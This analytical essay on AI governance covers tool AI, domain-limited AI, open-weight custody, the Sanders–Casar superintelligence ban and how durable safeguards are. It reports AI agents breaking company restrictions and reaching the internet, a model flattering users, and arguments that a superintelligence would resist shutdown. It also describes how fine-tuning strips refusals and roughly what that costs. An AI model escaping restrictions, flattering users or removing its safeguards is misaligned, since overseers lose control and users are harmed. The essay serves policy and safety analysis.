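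The physicist Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes building "tool AI" and avoiding systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, which Aguirre argues pose the greatest danger. An AI that lacks at least one of these properties can remain a tool. For example, a program that predicts protein structures may be extremely capable but lacks generality, while a chatbot may have very broad knowledge but little autonomy, doing nothing until somebody asks it a question.

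A developer could therefore make a tool through training, by keeping its knowledge narrow, or by limiting its autonomy. Aguirre does not rely on developers to do this voluntarily. He wants governments to cap the computing power anyone may use to train and run AI, and to impose the strictest legal liability on developers who combine all three properties.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to limit the AI's goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would produce theories that fit the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer.

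Developers usually train a language model to imitate human writing and then to produce answers that people approve of. Bengio thinks both kinds of training can give a model goals, because a model that imitates people can pick up their goals, and pleasing people is itself a goal. A Scientist AI would instead learn to treat a sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it, rather than as evidence that it is true.

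A Scientist AI would also take account of theories that are probably wrong. It would calculate the probability of an answer by adding up P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data) for all the theories. Suppose one theory has a 90% chance of being right and implies that a new drug has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, while a rival theory has a 10% chance of being right and implies a 50% chance of harm. A system that used only the more likely theory would report a risk of 1%. A Scientist AI would report 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.9%, and a doctor might well decide to wait. Bengio would also use such a system to supervise AI agents, by estimating the chance that a proposed action would do harm and blocking the action if the chance is too high.

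Bengio's 2025 paper proposes limiting AI by training it to have no goals. The paper is a research plan, and nobody yet knows whether a highly capable system trained this way would have no goals. The system would also need limits on its permitted uses, because someone could ask it which action would most likely cause a disaster and then take that action.

### Stated purposes and actual limits

A hospital that uses a general AI only for medicine shows its own intentions, but the AI can still do everything else it could do before, and a thief could use it for other purposes. Even a narrow system can be used against its purpose. A program that searches for effective drugs and rejects poisonous ones could search for poisons if someone reversed how it scores toxicity. Suleyman states an intention when he describes a technology "explicitly designed only to serve humanity", and his critics can fairly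 ask what in the technology makes the description true.

Designers can address this by building the purpose into the system, using limits that don't depend on its good behaviour. For example, they can leave knowledge of computer networks out of a medical program's training, and testers can then check that the program doesn't have it. An assistant with no access to a bank account can't spend the money in it unless it finds a way round the restriction.

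Most of Microsoft's code of conduct is a manual for training models to respect limits, which by Suleyman's own distinction is closer to alignment than to containment. When Microsoft published the draft, it had not trained any of its models on it. The company also asked the public where the wording was "too loose to evaluate", according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*.

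Even with better wording, Microsoft would have trouble checking that the training had worked. In a November press release, Microsoft (2026) admitted that existing controls can monitor much of the activity around a model, but can't show what happens inside it or verify its account of its own behaviour. The company is working with more than 40 organisations on standards to improve this. The problem is urgent because AI agents have already exceeded their assigned tasks in serious ways. For now, people can be more confident in limits on what a system knows or can reach than in training it to avoid certain actions.

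### A companion for everyone

Suleyman's essay describes three applications: medicine, clean energy and a companion for everyone. The companion would be an extremely broad product. It would have to know about school subjects, office work, family life and its user's private worries, and act on its user's behalf. It might talk to billions of people every day.

Clean energy is also broader than it sounds. Suleyman's list of tasks includes new materials, batteries, water systems, factories, supply chains and fusion. He calls his systems both "problem-oriented" and domain-specific, as though these were nearly the same, but solving a single problem can take almost every kind of knowledge.

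In his defence, Suleyman wrote only that his systems "tend towards the domain specific", and a companion with broad knowledge could be safe if it had little autonomy. In Aguirre's terms it would still be a tool. Microsoft's code fits this position, since its models should discourage unhealthy dependence and refuse to make major personal decisions for their users. The position is consistent, but such a companion would lack much of what makes focused AI seem easier to contain. Nobody can test it on every conversation it might have, and it would know a great deal about people and how to persuade them. Its safety would depend on limited autonomy alone, and users will often want it to do more without asking.

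Suleyman's forecasts make the domain limit look weaker still. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that AI would reach human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks within 12 to 18 months. Michael Davis, writing in May for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), complained that AI executives exploit the vagueness of words such as "intelligence" and "autonomy". "Domain-specific" is also vague if it covers both a program that reads X-rays and an assistant for every part of life.

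### The line between narrow and general AI

Suleyman may find it hard to define his terms better. Goertzel and Pitt knew of no rigorous test for telling narrow AI from general AI, and they doubted that anyone could write a workable legal definition. They asked how intelligent a conversational search engine, a call-centre chatbot or a cleaning robot would have to be before a government banned it. They also doubted that a government could enforce such a limit. If the law allowed investment firms to use only simple statistics, a programmer could quietly put in a more powerful learning algorithm.

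They were arguing in 2012 against government bans on general AI, but anyone who wants to permit only narrow AI faces the same difficulty. Modern language models have made it worse. A company can instruct a general model to discuss only medicine, and it will look like a medical program to a patient. But it keeps its other abilities, and a different instruction may bring them out.

However, laws often set exact limits on things that vary gradually. The danger of driving doesn't rise sharply at 30 miles an hour, but speed limits are still useful. A rule about AI has to be easy to check and leave a margin for safety, but it doesn't have to capture the true meaning of "general". A regulator could approve a medical system's training data, cap the computing power used to train it, or block its access to the internet without defining intelligence. Limits on access are especially easy to check, because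 someone has to grant the access.

These substitutes also misclassify some systems. A cap on computing power might prohibit a harmless weather model while permitting a smaller system with dangerous abilities. As developers find more efficient methods, they can train more capable systems under the same cap, so the regulator has to keep lowering it.

Connecting narrow systems to one another would create a further problem. Each of Drexler's services might pass a test for narrowness while the whole collection could do nearly anything. A regulator would therefore have to examine what systems can do together as well as alone. A domain limit can still be useful without a rigorous test, but it will work much better for developers who want to respect it than for those looking for a way around it.

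### Less restricted rivals

Suleyman admits that some developers won't want to respect such limits. He describes a "collective action problem", in which less safe forms of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely. He told Albergotti that people must be able to control AI in language they understand, even if this means giving up some capability. Current models do their internal work with long lists of numbers. A company that makes its AIs communicate only in plain words may lose to a competitor that doesn't.

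The independent writer Gwern Branwen had made a more general version of this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). An agent doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each step, so it is often more useful than a tool. It may also become more intelligent, because it can choose which information to gather and which calculations to do. If Branwen is right, customers and developers will keep pushing for more autonomous tools.

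One careful company can therefore do little to reduce the danger. In the earlier example, ten developers with open-ended systems probably see a failure within seven years. If one of them switches to focused AI, that becomes eight years. The danger goes away only if all ten switch and nobody replaces them.

Restricted AI has some commercial advantages. Albergotti argued that Microsoft's customers aren't asking for superintelligence and would be happy with average intelligence and superhuman reliability. Unpredictable AI needs expensive supervision, and few banks want an assistant that sets its own goals. Drexler similarly thought that services could meet most demands without an open-ended agent. This could make restricted AI profitable, but it wouldn't stop a rival from building something more dangerous for other customers or its own use.

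Microsoft is also under competitive pressure. Microsoft AI says on its website that it is building "the world's most capable AI systems". A company can't promise that and also give up as much capability as safety requires, unless it thinks its rivals will give up the same amount.

Suleyman's own answer is coordination between companies and governments. He called the draft code "a warning shot" and urged AI laboratories to start coordinating on safety. He also told CNBC that "Regulation is not a nasty, dangerous word", according to Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft AI Chief Warns Giving Artificial Intelligence Sense Of ‘Rights’*. This is the most direct answer to the problem of rivals, but it changes the policy. Microsoft can decide alone to build only focused AI, whereas stopping everyone else from building an open-ended superintelligence requires an enforceable ban, which would then provide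 most of the protection. Focused AI would make the ban easier to accept, because people who gave up superintelligence could still hope for many of the cures.

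## The cases for keeping control in few hands and for not building it

Suleyman's plan works only if somebody can stop other developers from building the dangerous kind of AI. Two rival proposals start from that problem. One would leave the most powerful systems with a few organisations that can guard them, and the other would ban anyone from building a superintelligence.

### Amodei's position on open weights

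In July 2026 American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American systems. Anthropic published a statement of Amodei's view on 27 July, three days after the technology companies' letter in favour of open weights. His position is narrower than the opposition to open weights that people often attribute to him.

He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they are useful to businesses, developers and researchers and cost users nothing except computing power. He writes that Anthropic has never advocated banning open weights. He argues that forbidding American companies to use Chinese models would do little for safety, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

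Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for permanent military superiority or repression. Open weights hardly matter to this fear, because the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. To prevent such an outcome, he wants to keep advanced chips out of China and stop Chinese companies from distilling American models on a large scale.

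Amodei also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. Open weights may add to these risks because developers can't easily monitor released models and can't withdraw them. He proposes mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. The tests would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation, since it has no interest in biological attacks either.

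Amodei agrees with much of the companies' letter but rejects its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, and wants tests to settle the question.

One test for all models would still affect open and closed ones differently. Suppose testers find that a model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. A company that hosts the model can still limit who uses that ability, but a company that wants to publish the weights has to show that the model will stay safe after strangers alter it. A superintelligence would almost certainly have dangerous capabilities, so unless somebody finds a way to make safeguards permanent, Amodei's rule would leave it with the few companies able to host and guard it. His position is therefore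 a case for keeping control in few hands, although his statement doesn't draw that conclusion.

Testing before release may also come too late. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes how more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and worked together to break the company's restrictions. This happened without a release, so a test meant to catch such behaviour has to take place during development, in an environment the model can't escape.

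Several people in Washington wanted some form of testing that summer. Shepard and Eastland, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, reported that Senator Mark Warner had called for mandatory tests and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator. But the Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

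### Why fewer holders might be safer

Custody appeals to people who fear rare individuals with extreme aims. If each of N users has an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose p is one in a hundred million. A catastrophe is then almost certain with a billion users, but the chance is only about one in 100,000 with a thousand. This calculation leaves out what other users might do to stop an attack, and the possibility that the thousand abuse a power nobody else has. But it shows why someone who trusts nearly everybody can still oppose giving everybody a dangerous tool.

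*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies this reasoning to governments. It is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They point out that rival states have long worked to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists, because no state gains when terrorists have them. They think states have the same reason to keep the most dangerous AI from terrorists.

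Their non-proliferation policy has three parts. Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium, to know where the chips are and stop smuggling. Developers would guard the weights of the most capable models against spies and thieves. Developers would also build in safeguards against harmful requests and check the identity of customers who want dangerous capabilities.

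*Superintelligence Strategy* envisages a few wary states holding powerful AI and stopping one another from going too far, rather than a single trustworthy guardian. It predicts that if one state tries to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps later with strikes on data centres. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It also warns against a secret American crash programme to build superintelligence, because China would have strong reason to sabotage it.

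The comparison with uranium works much better for chips than for weights. Chips are physical, scarce and hard to make, so inspectors can count them. Weights are a computer file, which a thief can copy without removing the original.

Other developers can also reach the same capabilities without stealing anything. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were only a few months behind the leading models in cybersecurity. If that gap persists, a company that keeps a dangerous capability to itself delays its spread by a few months. For a longer delay, restrictions would also have to bind the developers just behind the leaders, including the Chinese ones. Amodei therefore has a good reason to want global tests, but binding all these developers is the hardest part of his proposal to achieve.

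### Who profits from the rules

Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with cheap open ones. Critics therefore suspect that its warnings are good for business. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, has accused the company of lobbying to hamper Chinese competitors. He also thinks a testing agency would be "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Fortune (2026) reported his prediction that models would wait in long queues for approval while China ignored the rules.

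Mike Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, argued in more detail in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) that Anthropic would allow open models but ban everything that makes them good. He meant distillation in particular, which he considers a way of learning from a stronger model's answers rather than theft. Leading AI companies trained their models on whatever text they could find, and Anthropic had to pay a large settlement over its library of pirated books. Masnick added that distilled models are likely to be weaker than the originals and to appear later.

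Masnick also thinks restrictions would backfire. Much of the internet came to run on Linux, and the next generation of software may be built on an open-weight model. Today's leading open models are Chinese. If America restricts open weights, he argues, programmers will build that software on foreign models.

Amodei answers that protecting American companies from competition "has never been my goal". He opposed a ban on American businesses using Chinese models, the measure that would have protected Anthropic most directly. The tests he proposes would also apply to Anthropic's products and exempt small developers. But large companies can absorb the cost of testing more easily than medium-sized competitors can, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya thought that restricting access might favour large AI companies without keeping advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers.

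Commercial motives are a poor guide, since Anthropic's two biggest rivals signed the companies' letter and, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) noted, share its business model. A more useful question is which of Amodei's measures would make sense if Anthropic had nothing to gain. Testing a model for its ability to help with a biological attack clearly would, and Masnick's points about distillation don't count against it. The proposed crackdown on distillation is harder to separate from Anthropic's interests, since it protects the company's investment. But if custody is to last more than a few months, something has to slow the followers, and distillation is one of the cheapest ways for them to catch up.

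### The case for not building it

Keeping a superintelligence in few hands is safe only if those people can control it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody could control one built with anything like current methods.

The argument against building superintelligence begins with how developers make a modern AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, rather than writing down its goals, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. Evolution similarly shaped people to like sweet food because sweetness was a sign of energy, but people then invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. An AI that pleased its trainers might likewise pursue something quite different once it had new options.

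Yudkowsky and Soares think very few of the goals an AI might end up with would be best served by keeping people alive. People use land, energy and materials that the AI could put to other uses, and they might try to switch it off. A superintelligence could win such a conflict. Its makers can't work by trial and error, because the first serious failure with a system that powerful would leave no chance to try again.

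If this is right, rules about access and use don't address the main danger, because it hardly matters who instructs a system that pursues its own goals, or what they ask for. A doctor who asks it for a cancer drug would be in as much danger as a dictator who asks it for a weapon. Keeping control in few hands has the same weakness, because the staff of a well-guarded laboratory can also build something they don't understand.

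Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident than most researchers. Training might produce goals close enough to the intended ones, and engineers might learn enough from the failures of weaker systems to avoid a fatal one. But even someone who thinks a superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone could reasonably support a ban, if waiting is possible and further research might reduce the risk.

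The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for this kind of wait, with a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that people can develop it safely and controllably. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, signed it. Senator Bernie Sanders's staff later quoted it in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of his bill to halt the construction of new AI data centres.

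The statement doesn't oppose AI in general, and its introduction says that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity. While in force, the prohibition would rule out even a friendly superintelligence. Its supporters believe that people can have a good future without a superintelligence for now, and that waiting will make a friendly one more likely.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, have tried to turn this idea into law. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. It would also pause development of other advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has written safety rules.

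The wording of the bill's central definition has already changed. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September 2026, defined a system as superintelligent if it could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Many people would say that the leading chatbots already meet that test. The bill they introduced later that month required a system to exceed human performance "across most domains", according to their press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. This is still a lower bar than Bostrom's definition. Whether a system meets the bill's definition depends largely on whether a court compares it with an average adult or with the best expert in each field.

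Under the bill, a system also counts as superintelligent, even if its abilities are narrow, if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists several, including the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

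The pause has a simpler test: it covers systems whose training took at least 10^25 operations, a figure the head of the new department would adjust every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not yet public. Afterwards, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. People who recklessly break certain rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*).

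The sponsors' summaries list no exemption for medicine, although Casar said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". Most narrow medical systems are small enough to avoid the pause. ESM3, a large protein model from 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold. But a hospital wanting to fine-tune a leading general model to read scans would have to wait, and a virology program that could help design a biological weapon might fall under the permanent ban whatever its size and purpose. The bill would therefore not affect much of the narrow AI that Suleyman first described, but it would stop much of the general AI that companies now want to use in medicine.

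Some employees of leading AI companies support the bill. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quoted Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games." Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill's sponsors for taking the danger seriously but did not endorse it and asked for a more measured approach.

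Both versions of the bill, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, are still in committee. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Landes reported in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that their prospects have improved since Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a ban to top the party's agenda on its first day in control. But President Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence", and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

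### Whether a ban could work

Goertzel and Pitt argued in 2012 that a ban on AGI would fail and might do more harm than good. They imagined an "AGI Sputnik" moment, an achievement that makes it obvious to the public and politicians that human-level AI is close. Before that moment, they thought, no government would give up the benefits of early AI to avoid a danger that still looked like science fiction. After it, some countries might ban the work, but others would hurry ahead to get the benefits, and the technology would change faster than diplomats could negotiate.

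Goertzel and Pitt allowed one exception, which was that countries might have time to agree on treaties like those for nuclear weapons if progress stalled after the Sputnik moment. But the nuclear treaties haven't worked perfectly, even though foreign governments can detect a nuclear test from far away, and Goertzel and Pitt thought that secret AI research would be much harder to discover. A ban that many countries broke would move the work from cooperating developed nations to "rogue nations". That might slow it a little, but it would also make it less likely that the first AGI came from people who cared about ethics.

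This objection depends on how much safer the careful developers are. Suppose that without a ban, a careful group would build the first superintelligence with a 20% chance of disaster, while a careless group would have a 60% chance. If q is the chance that a careless group evades the ban and builds it, the chance of disaster under the ban is 0.6q. The ban therefore lowers the risk if q is less than one third. If the careful group's chance of disaster were only 5%, q would have to be less than one twelfth. Yudkowsky and Soares think both kinds of developer would almost certainly fail, so for them any ban that might hold is better than none. These calculations ignore the benefits of success, which would count against a ban.

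The cumulative chance of evasion also grows with time, and at 2% a year it reaches a third after about 20 years. A long delay could still be worth it if researchers used the time to make the careful option safer. This is one reason to make a ban conditional, as the *Statement on Superintelligence* does.

Supporters of a ban can argue much more strongly than in 2012 that violations would be detected. A small team might then have hoped to write an AGI on ordinary computers, but today's leading models need huge amounts of specialised hardware. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. At that rate, 10,000 of them need about a month to reach the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $14 million. Leading developers now use far more hardware than this, in data centres so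 large that satellites can see them and electricity companies have to plan for them. A few governments could also control the supply of chips, because nearly all the most advanced AI chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

Yudkowsky and Soares would use this bottleneck to enforce a treaty. They suggest making it illegal to own more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 outside internationally monitored sites. They would also stop people from publishing research into more efficient AI, and they accept that the treaty's members might have to destroy a data centre if its operators refused inspection. The threat to do so would have to be credible to a nuclear power, which is a serious difficulty.

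Large-scale training is easy to see, but other ways of improving AI are less visible. Amodei himself complains of "rampant" chip smuggling and says distillation needs much less computing power than training from scratch. Researchers also keep finding more efficient methods. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued for four years, a developer could do with about 160 chips what now takes 10,000. Anyone can also use models with open weights as a starting point, so every powerful open release makes a later ban harder to enforce.

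A ban might still work. A superintelligence might need far more hardware than current models do, and if only enormous projects are dangerous, inspectors don't have to catch every small one. But the amount of hardware that triggers an inspection would have to fall every year, and inspectors would eventually have to look for projects the size of a university's computer room.

Governments also have to want a ban. Casar said some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. They have a point, because a pause in America alone could give a less careful government time to catch up, which is what Amodei fears most. The bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the pause would begin at once, before any other country had agreed to one. Amodei argues that China can't build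 more powerful models than America without American chips. If he is right, export controls would give America some time to negotiate. His critics reply that cutting off chips mainly encourages China to develop its own chip industry. If they are right, the controls would gradually weaken one of the best means of enforcing a worldwide ban.

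## Whether limits on use survive the release of a model

Like a ban on superintelligence, a rule that an AI may do only beneficial work has to be enforced. Limits on the use of an existing model can rely on a licence, training that makes the model refuse, gaps in the model's knowledge, or a server whose owner can refuse requests. Only some of these still work once outsiders have the model's weights.

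### What enforces a limit

A licence is a legal promise, so it works best on people with something to lose in a lawsuit. A hospital that accepts a licence for medical use is easy to find and has money and a reputation to protect. Somebody planning an attack is already risking prison and won't worry about a breach of contract. The developer also has to discover the breach. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes ways of working out which earlier model a given model descends from. These could help to enforce licences, but investigators first need access to the suspect model, and nobody will find a copy kept on a private computer. According to the American research institute RAND, models and AI agents are already spreading faster than any government can track.

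Trained refusals are part of the weights, so every copy has them, but anyone with a copy can train it further. Filters are separate programs, and a user who runs the model at home can leave them off.

Knowledge left out of a model's training is also missing from every copy, and this is harder to reverse because the user has to supply that knowledge. Biologists have used both this method and refusal by a server. According to *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper on a model of viral proteins, the web server for the protein-structure program AlphaFold 3 refuses to make predictions for certain viral proteins. The developers of two open models, Evo and ESM3-open, instead left viral data out of the training, since users would run the models themselves, without a server to refuse requests.

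A developer has the most control over a model when it runs the model on its own servers, where it can also correct mistakes. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year it released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and it could not replace the copies people had downloaded in the same way. People download that model more than three million times a month from Hugging Face alone.

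### Refusals and the gpt-oss study

Tamper resistance is how much effort someone with a model's weights needs to remove a safeguard. Researchers often measure it in steps of fine-tuning, each of which adjusts the weights slightly. Designers often report that their safeguards withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers attack the same safeguards, the best have lasted only several hundred steps, even among methods designed to resist tampering, according to Casper and colleagues. The few that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Thousands of open models with their safeguards removed are already in circulation.

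Safeguards are hard to compare because researchers test them with different attacks and measures. To make comparison easier, *TamperBench* (2026) tests 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. Developers seldom publish such tests of their own models. As far as Casper and colleagues know, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with deliberately harmful fine-tuning before release.

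*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build an equivalent model from scratch. They first retrained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

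The retrained model improved a lot in biology, partly because it had stopped refusing, but it beat OpenAI's closed model o3 on only one of four internal tests, by a single point. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help towards creating a known threat. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. The extra training made little difference to its hacking ability. On simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed this work and concluded that the model did not reach High even after retraining.

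OpenAI therefore released gpt-oss because the model was weak. Its refusals failed completely, but the release still looked acceptable because gpt-oss couldn't do very much harm without them. This was a sensible way to decide in August 2025, but the argument gets worse as open models improve, and within a year Kimi K3 had come close to the best American systems. The same argument couldn't justify publishing a superintelligence, because a superintelligence would be capable enough to be dangerous.

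OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with open models that people could already download, and found that it added little danger. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on this comparison alone, because small increases can add up. If each new release is allowed to be 5% more dangerous than the best existing open model, the danger could more than double after 15 releases.

### Leaving knowledge out

OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues saw no clear effect, though a model can still learn a great deal from half a dataset. In biology, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way.

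In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a more thorough version. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), on 550 billion tokens, or pieces of text. The models differed mainly in how much text related to biological threats the researchers had removed. A search for suspicious terms picked out the documents, and in the less strict version a second program reviewed some of them before discarding any. The strictest filter removed about 8% of all documents. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

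The researchers tested the models with questions on fairly harmless biology as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Each original question had four possible answers, and choosing the longest one was right 46% of the time, so the researchers set aside the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the remaining questions, and no better than chance in one format, but their other abilities did not suffer.

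The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text restored none of the knowledge, but it quickly broke a safeguard the researchers had added after training. Resistance to unrelated fine-tuning is useful in itself, because most people who adapt an open model mean no harm and could otherwise remove its safeguards by accident.

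Still, a tenfold increase can leave the total small. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run a hundred steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing, provided the attacker has suitable text. The text may be harder to obtain, since the collection that O'Brien and colleagues used cost its makers over $200,000, including the test questions, and was deliberately limited to less dangerous material. Filtering may therefore stop a malicious amateur, but reversing it would be a minor expense for a government.

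Filtering also works only for some kinds of limit. It can remove precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but it doesn't reliably remove attitudes, such as a willingness to insult people or to help with a crime. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or obliging. A rule that an AI may do only beneficial work largely concerns purposes, and no one has found which documents to remove to make a model well-meaning.

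Harmful uses are even harder to separate from beneficial ones in subjects where both rely on the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues give the example of computer security, where people who defend a system need to understand how others attack it.

### Viruses missing from biological models

Models of genes and proteins allow a cleaner test, because researchers can say exactly which organisms they left out of the training data. The open-weight model Evo 2 was trained on genomes from across the living world, but its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants).

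Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how long this exclusion would last in the seven-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. After less than an hour of training on closely related viruses, on a single H100 chip, the model could handle a species it had never seen. Training on more distantly related viruses helped much less, with an improvement of about 20% in one family and no significant improvement in another.

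Wei and colleagues also measured how well Evo 2 ranked the effects of mutations in viruses that infect people. They compared its rankings with laboratory results, using a correlation where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Retraining took 29 hours on an H100 and raised the score from 0.03 to 0.16. This brought Evo 2 close to a protein model trained on viruses, but 0.16 is a poor score, so retraining restored only a weak ability. More worryingly for data filtering, Evo 2's internal workings already contained some of the relevant information before retraining. This is not very surprising, since viruses use the machinery of the cells they infect, and a model can learn a lot about that machinery from the cells.

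Wei and colleagues had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they could not measure exactly how much capability the exclusion had removed. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own protein models in matching versions, with and without viral proteins in the training data, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

The filter mainly reduced performance on viral proteins, and it became more selective as the models grew. Larger models are usually better at predicting the effects of mutations. The filtered models got 99% of this improvement for non-viral proteins but only 36% for viral ones. However, further training on the proteins the filter had removed restored nearly all of the lost performance at every model size. For the largest model, this training cost between $47 and $79.

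The cost of recovery rose with the size of the model. Each of the last two steps up made the model four to five times as large. The first multiplied the cost by between 9 and 16, and the second by between 3 and 6. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models, but their figures leave this very uncertain. Restoring the knowledge of a model with 3 trillion parameters would cost about $80,000 if the cost grows in proportion to size, and about $80 million if it grows with the square of size. A well-funded criminal group might be able to pay $80,000 but almost certainly couldn't pay $80 million.

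The filter would also leave a scientist looking for an HIV drug worse off, because most of the measured loss in performance was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Performance on some other families hardly changed. Maiwald and colleagues measured how well the model makes predictions, and nobody yet knows how to convert such scores into a risk of harm, so it is unclear how much this loss would improve safety.

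### What a system can look up or work out

O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and had their models answer either from memory or with the relevant abstract supplied. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. One safeguard added after training could prevent this, but none of the defences, alone or together, withstood a combination of attacks.

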